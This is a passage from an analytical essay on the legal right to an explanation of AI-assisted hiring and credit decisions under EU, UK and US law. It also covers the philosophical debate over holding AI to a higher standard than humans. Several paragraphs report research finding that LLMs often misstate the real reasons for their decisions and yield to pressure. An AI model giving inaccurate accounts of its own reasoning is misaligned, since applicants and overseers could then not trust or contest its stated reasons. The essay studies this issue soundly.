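The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she could understand which of her data the system had used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how the system had used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person can't use either. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested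 that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

The Court chose this standard because the right exists to help people give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, as they are entitled to do. They can't do so properly without knowing the reasons. In Debevoise's terms, the Court requires a mixture of process and rationale. Even a complete log of an LLM's activations would be useless for contesting a decision.

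The Court's suggestion about different data helps firms that use LLMs, because counterfactual tests can supply this information. But the Court was discussing a credit profile and left the assessment to the Vienna court, so a few such comparisons may not always be enough. An unchecked self-explanation from the model might not meet the "actually applied" standard.

The person who receives an explanation still has difficulty checking it. CK has a right to see whether her own data is correct, but the ruling gives her no automatic right to see other people's scores. If an organisation objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled against an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A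 hiring firm therefore couldn't refuse all explanation just because its prompt was confidential.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a recruiter seriously considers the model's score along with the rest of the file, the right may not apply. But a firm can't avoid the right just by adding another company to the process. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the earlier *SCHUFA* ruling, under which a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. A vendor's résumé score might also count as one if the firm nearly always follows it.

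Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions. According to the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the organisation using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- The organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for recruitment. (Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.)
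- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right.

The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The first is a process explanation and the second is close to a rationale. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from European consumer organisations, argues that these explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical impact because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. That is plausible for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 could make a real difference where a person decides with the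 help of a score.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that delayed the record-keeping duties, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems like the résumé scorer. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026, which the amended *Article 113* retains. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also notes that the postponement is limited to Chapter III. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. An employer could argue that no hiring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 as well if they had meant to.

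Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by civil society groups published by EDRi, objects that this encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft sponsored, calls it "a strategically valuable opportunity". The guide mentions only the Chapter III duties as not applying to older systems, but the amended article refers to the whole regulation, so it may also remove the right to an explanation.

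A vendor might also claim that its tool only does preparatory work for a human decision, since the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. CMS gives the example of software that organises CVs into a searchable database. The claim would be hard to defend for a résumé scorer, because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people.

### The UK rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act replaced the old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now generally make significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement, although stricter conditions apply if it uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. It must give people information about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and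 obtain human intervention.

People in the UK also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts can take the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks for a concise rationale, which is more than the wording of the Act requires. As with the EU's GDPR, these duties don't apply when a person makes the decision.

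### What the rejected applicant could demand

| | A recruiter decided | The model decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| US | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, with exceptions in some states |
| EU | A copy of the applicant's data, but usually no reasons | The data, an explanation of how the firm used it to reach the result, and usually a human review |
| UK | Much the same as in the EU | Information about the decision and its logic, and a human review |

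In the US, a lender that rejected the applicant would have to give the principal reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. A hiring firm normally doesn't have to give reasons in either case. If an outside vendor compiled information about the applicant and sold the firm a score, the applicant could argue that the score was a consumer report and that the firm should have sent a notice. The CFPB published a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring in 2024, but it also withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025. Even if the argument succeeded, the applicant would receive only a notice and a chance to dispute the information, not the reasons for the score of 4.

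California is an exception. From 1 January 2027, its privacy regulations will require larger businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgement for hiring to explain the technology's logic and the outcome to applicants who ask.

In the EU, an applicant rejected by a recruiter can request a copy of the personal data the firm holds. This probably includes the recruiter's notes, since the Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. If the recruiter took no notes, the copy may contain little. In *Meister* (2012), a software developer suspected that a company had turned her down because of her sex, age and origin. The Court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence when a court considers whether to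 presume discrimination.

If the model rejected the applicant without human involvement, the firm would first have to show that EU law allowed the decision. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what people may object to. EU guidelines accept that a firm with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to draw up a shortlist. A firm with 200 would find it harder to argue that it needed the software.

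The firm would then have to explain the score. In the earlier tests, the university affected the score far more than management experience did, so a letter that gave a lack of management experience as the reason would not describe the principles actually applied. An accurate letter would have to mention the university, which might embarrass the firm and would give the applicant something to contest.

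Once Article 86 clearly applies, a recruiter who decides with the help of the score will owe the applicant an explanation of the score's role and the main elements of her decision. Oddly, she would usually owe no explanation if she had rejected the same résumé without any AI.

None of these individual rights would show the applicant how the model treats other people. Smith points out that explaining why someone was denied a benefit may not reveal systemic bias in the data.

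## Should AI decisions be held to a higher standard than human ones?

Philosophers disagree about this, partly because they have different ideas of what an explanation is for. The main argument against a higher standard is that people can't fully explain their decisions either. The main arguments in favor are that AI can go wrong in unfamiliar ways and that a single model can repeat the same mistake for many employers.

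### The equal opacity argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, gave an influential version of the equal opacity argument. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can't fully say what caused their decisions, and they often make up their reasons afterwards.
2. Society accepts such reasons as good enough, even from judges and loan officers.
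3. AI systems can supply reasons of the same kind that are no less accurate.
4. Nothing else about AI justifies asking more of it.
5. Therefore, reasons of this kind should be enough for AI decisions too.

In a 2018 report, a committee of the UK House of Lords considered it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate a full and satisfactory explanation, even if this delayed its use. Zerilli and colleagues object that nobody asks this of a judge. People explain decisions by citing beliefs and aims, for example that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving to buy a home. A description of Mary's neurons would be more complete but much less useful. An AI system might give a comparable explanation by telling a driver that driving less at night would have led to cheaper insurance.

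Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and dispute only what form it should take. They also think a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

The premise about people looks weaker than it did in 2019, since Morris and colleagues found that people can report the reasons for some choices quite accurately. The premise about AI is also doubtful when an LLM explains its own decisions, because LLMs often get the main reason wrong. That premise is more plausible if the firm works out the reasons by testing the model.

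### Debevoise's claim of parity

Debevoise argues that for most decisions made with generative AI, firms can already achieve explainability "on par with what is expected with human decision making". In one of its examples, a loan officer who turns down an applicant may not know whether her view of the economy influenced her, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's side business would keep making money.

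The word "expected" makes this claim easier to defend. A rejected job applicant in the US can usually expect no explanation from a recruiter, so a firm using a model could match that by saying nothing. If parity instead means giving the main reasons accurately, the firm would first have to test its model.

Debevoise doesn't conclude that firms should let AI make hiring decisions alone. Being able to explain a model's choices as well as a recruiter's wouldn't justify that, because the model could still choose worse candidates.

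### Why people ask more of machines

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suggest that people only think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. In each of three online experiments, about 400 people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Half first had to explain the process in detail.

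| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing the same risk | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing the same interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist examining scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm examining the same scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

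When people tried to explain the judge's decision, the difference between how well they felt they understood the judge and the algorithm fell from 1.39 points to 0.19. For recruiters it fell from 1.77 to 0.80, so people still felt they understood the recruiter better than the algorithm, and some of that remaining difference may reflect real understanding.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision and assume others make it in much the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that judging a defendant's risk is easy and others that it is very difficult. After trying to explain how a judge does it, participants who had been told it was easy lowered their rating of their own understanding by 1.38 points, while those told it was difficult lowered theirs by only 0.48. What participants were told did not significantly affect the drop for the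 algorithm.

This may explain why people accept a recruiter's silence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to ask more of an algorithm. The ratings also measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not how well they could have predicted it. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it might be harmful to demand more transparency from algorithms that are opaque but more accurate than people. The British Psychological Society points out that this argument depends on the algorithm being more accurate, which someone would have to show with clear evidence for each use.

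### Two situations that may justify a stricter standard

In 2022 the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh described two kinds of situation in which AI should face a stricter standard. In the first, a system fails because of its design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so the software pushed the nose down. Zerilli and colleagues ask for the kind of reason given by "The system calculated that the plane was climbing too steeply." That explanation is accurate, but it wouldn't help prevent another crash, because engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor.

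Human behaviour sometimes needs a similar explanation, for instance when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can give such an explanation for most human decisions, while engineers can examine an algorithm's design and change it. In their view, this makes people more responsible for what algorithms do and gives them a reason to hold algorithms to a higher standard. Zerilli and colleagues accept that there is reason to make any decision as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

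This argument works well for the software around the résumé scorer. If that software drops the second page of every résumé, a list of reasons for each score may never reveal the fault, but the firm should be able to find it. The argument is weaker for the LLM itself, because its developers don't design what it learns.

In the second situation, a system relies on factors that mean nothing to people. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that recognises dogs in photographs by combining the values of certain pixels in a strange formula. Someone might discover that turning one pixel blue would change the answer, but this is hardly a reason, and it might not hold for the next photograph. An explanation in ordinary words would only approximate what the network computes, and nobody could check whether it was faithful. They conclude that people would have to rely on explanations of the system's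 design.

Explanations are easier to check for a résumé, because it states facts in ordinary language and the firm can change them to see how the score changes. If an explanation correctly predicts the scores of altered résumés, it is probably good enough for the applicant. If no explanation does, describing the LLM's design won't help much either, and the firm has a good reason not to use the model for this decision.

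### Reasons as commitments

The philosopher Uwe Peters argued in 2022 that the equal opacity argument overlooks how giving a reason can influence a person's later decisions. Suppose a recruiter tells a colleague that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she interviews someone with even less experience the next day, the colleague may accuse her of inconsistency, so she has a motive to make experience count from now on. Her explanation then becomes a better guide to her future decisions, even if it was false when she gave it.

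Peters contrasts this with tools such as LIME, which describe a model but don't affect it. Suppose a tool reports that a model predicts reoffending from age, when the model really uses ethnicity and the two are correlated in the data. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices.

Peters cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiment, in which people defended a choice of photograph they hadn't made. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), people who chose between the same faces again tended to pick the one they had defended, although they had originally rejected it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), people got false feedback about political opinions they had just expressed. Many didn't notice and defended the opposite view. Their opinions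 were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the same method in Argentina but, unlike earlier research in Sweden, found no change in voting intentions. People were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

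Faulty memory might explain some of the effect too. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which people later recalled their original answers. When they had failed to notice an alteration, 68% of their answers moved towards the false version. For unaltered statements, only 19% of answers changed at all. People who stick to a choice they never made may therefore be misremembering what they chose rather than keeping a commitment.

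Even if Peters is right, the commitment doesn't help the applicant who received the false reason. Peters accepts that it can't change what caused the original decision. The commitment could make the recruiter more predictable for later applicants. Researchers could test this by estimating her revealed weights before and after she explains her decisions to colleagues.

Peters also argues that an expert's intuition can come from good reasons even if the expert can't explain it. A doctor may have learned the reasons for a rule, applied it until it became automatic, and then forgotten them. But Peters acknowledges that people can absorb prejudices in the same way. The contrast between human experts and AI is also less sharp for LLMs, which learn from human writing and feedback, than for a system that learns only from correlations in medical records.

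### Could a model's reasons bind it?

Within one conversation, what a model has written can constrain its later answers to some extent, because that text becomes part of its input. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model made a choice that stayed in the conversation. Its later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations also followed the choice.

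Models can also favour an answer because it is labelled as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep its earlier answer when that answer was visible, but not when the prompt attributed it to another LLM. In that case, the model changed its answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the earlier answer was hidden.

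These commitments are easy to break. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen LLMs choose the better of two chatbot responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. People did much worse in a similar test, missing 91% of the switches. But when Wu described the models' choices correctly and pressed them to change their minds, they typically gave way about 91% of the time.

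Some models also seemed to rely on the wording of their earlier reply. When that reply contained a choice but no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

The firm's model scores each résumé in a new conversation, so a reason it gives one applicant does not affect how it scores the next. The firm could create that connection by instructing the model to give most weight to management experience and ignore where applicants studied, then testing whether the scores change accordingly. This would be the firm's commitment, and applicants could hold the firm to it whether it used a recruiter or a model.

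Zerilli and colleagues consider a related objection, that an employer can dismiss a recruiter for misconduct but can't punish an algorithm. They reply that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them astray, while machines have no such motives. This is a fair reply about the model, but the firm and its vendor do have motives, such as saving money on testing.

### Equal transparency, different risks

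Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to accept that AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this settles the matter. The argument is roughly this:

1. People can accept the hidden part of human decisions because it is similar in everyone, changes slowly and is fairly safe.
2. The hidden part of AI decisions varies between systems, changes quickly and may lead to choices that no person would make.
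3. An AI system can therefore be as transparent as a person and still be more dangerous.
4. So transparency that is good enough for people may not be good enough for AI.

Hill's extreme example of what could go wrong is an AI that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. A more ordinary worry is that AI will discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for. Hill doesn't consider it a double standard to distrust AI for these reasons, because the same test applies to people. If new kinds of humans appeared whose hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable as AI's, nobody should trust them with important decisions either.

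AI has some unfamiliar faults. In subliminal learning, for example, a model picks up a preference from lists of numbers, and a recruiter would not come to favour a university that way. But Hill excuses opaque human decisions too easily, because hidden prejudice has kept many people out of jobs.

Hill's reasoning also supports a demand for safety more directly than a demand for explanations. If long experience and thorough testing showed that a model's errors were predictable and mild, the model would come closer to meeting Hill's standard, even if nobody could explain how it worked. Good-sounding reasons for each score wouldn't provide that evidence, and Hill warns that they could disguise the danger.

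### The argument from scale

A recruiter with a hidden bias affects the applicants to one firm. If thousands of firms use the same model, they may all reject the same person for the same bad reason.

Some of the best evidence comes from an older kind of hiring software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examines 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and machine learning models used the results to decide whether to recommend them. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate of about 42%, only about 0.02% would have been rejected from all ten (0.418¹⁰). This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied by position, but the 4% also exceeded what chance would produce after accounting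 for that variation.

Bommasani and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants in that experiment failed everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected by chance. The two datasets aren't fully comparable, since the experiment covered only entry-level jobs.

LLMs may produce a similar pattern. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models from different developers choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If the models had chosen independently and at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual figure was 5.6% for the base models, which had learned only to predict text, and 17.3%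 after the further training that turns them into assistants.

Agreement between models isn't always a fault. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the models getting better at matching candidates to jobs, and ten good recruiters would also agree about a weak candidate. The difference by age is harder to defend. After the further training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, although their profiles differed only in graduation date. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that models tend to agree even when they are wrong. LLMs from different companies may therefore be more alike than Hill assumes.

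In reply to the argument from scale, Zerilli and colleagues say that some human decisions, such as those of supreme court judges, also affect millions of people. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. But by that rule, a model that screens applicants for thousands of employers should meet a stricter standard than a single recruiter.

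Better explanations of individual scores wouldn't solve this problem. An applicant might receive ten rejection letters that each truthfully mention a lack of experience, and still not know that the same model was used in all ten decisions. Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators measure how far different firms' biases are correlated, because a single firm can't easily find this out.

### Can AI make discrimination easier to detect?

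*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that, with the right regulation, discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm's decisions than in a person's. A recruiter accused of discrimination may lie or may not know why she made her decision. Investigators can't predict what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but they can change an applicant's details and run it again.

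Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", the algorithm that scores applicants, from the "trainer", the algorithm that uses past data to create the screener. Investigators can ask what outcome the trainer was set to predict and which data it used. For example, a firm might have trained its screener to find salespeople who would bring in the most revenue. A court could then consider whether that was a reasonable goal, without guessing what a recruiter was looking for.

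Investigators can do this only if firms keep the training data and other components. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and warn that without proper safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect.

They wrote about algorithms trained to predict a particular outcome, and noted that other kinds need a separate analysis. What they say about the screener also applies to LLMs, as long as the same version is still available. For example, Karvonen and Marks found hidden bias by changing the names on résumés.

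An LLM can use such a test while making a decision. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) let two models check what they would have answered without information about race and gender, and the models overwhelmingly adopted that answer.

Kleinberg and colleagues' argument about the trainer mostly doesn't apply to LLMs. Nobody trained the firm's LLM to predict who would do well in this job, so there was no choice of outcome for investigators to examine, and the training data is hard to examine too. Open models are a partial exception. Ai2 publishes intermediate versions of its OLMo models, and Bone and colleagues used them to trace an increase in age bias to the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers.

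Somebody also has to check the results for each position, because overall figures can miss disparities. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 10.6% of the positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants.

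The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Nobody could have 495 recruiters reassess all those applicants under the same conditions.

If a model is much easier to test than a recruiter, a firm has less excuse for not testing it. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument in favour of algorithms can therefore also justify asking more of the firms that use them.

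### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Some of these disagreements are about what explanations are for. Zerilli and colleagues want an explanation to justify a decision to the person it affects, so they compare AI with a judge who gives reasons. Günther, Kasirzadeh and Hill are more concerned with finding faults and dangers, which such reasons may not reveal. For Peters, a reason is partly a promise about future decisions.

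The standard may depend on what the explanation is for, and no experiment can show which purpose matters most. If the applicant wants to contest the score of 4, there is little reason to demand more from a model than from a recruiter, because the applicant needs the true main reasons in both cases. But if the aim is to find a fault before it affects applicants to thousands of firms, it makes sense to subject a widely used model to tests and record-keeping that would be excessive for one recruiter.

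Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers could test whether recruiters or LLMs more accurately report their reasons for judging the same résumés, and whether recruiters' later decisions become more consistent with the reasons they gave. They could also compare how often applicants are rejected by every firm they apply to when firms use LLMs and when they use recruiters. Researchers would find it harder to establish whether AI makes more dangerous mistakes than people do, because they can only test for mistakes that someone has thought of.
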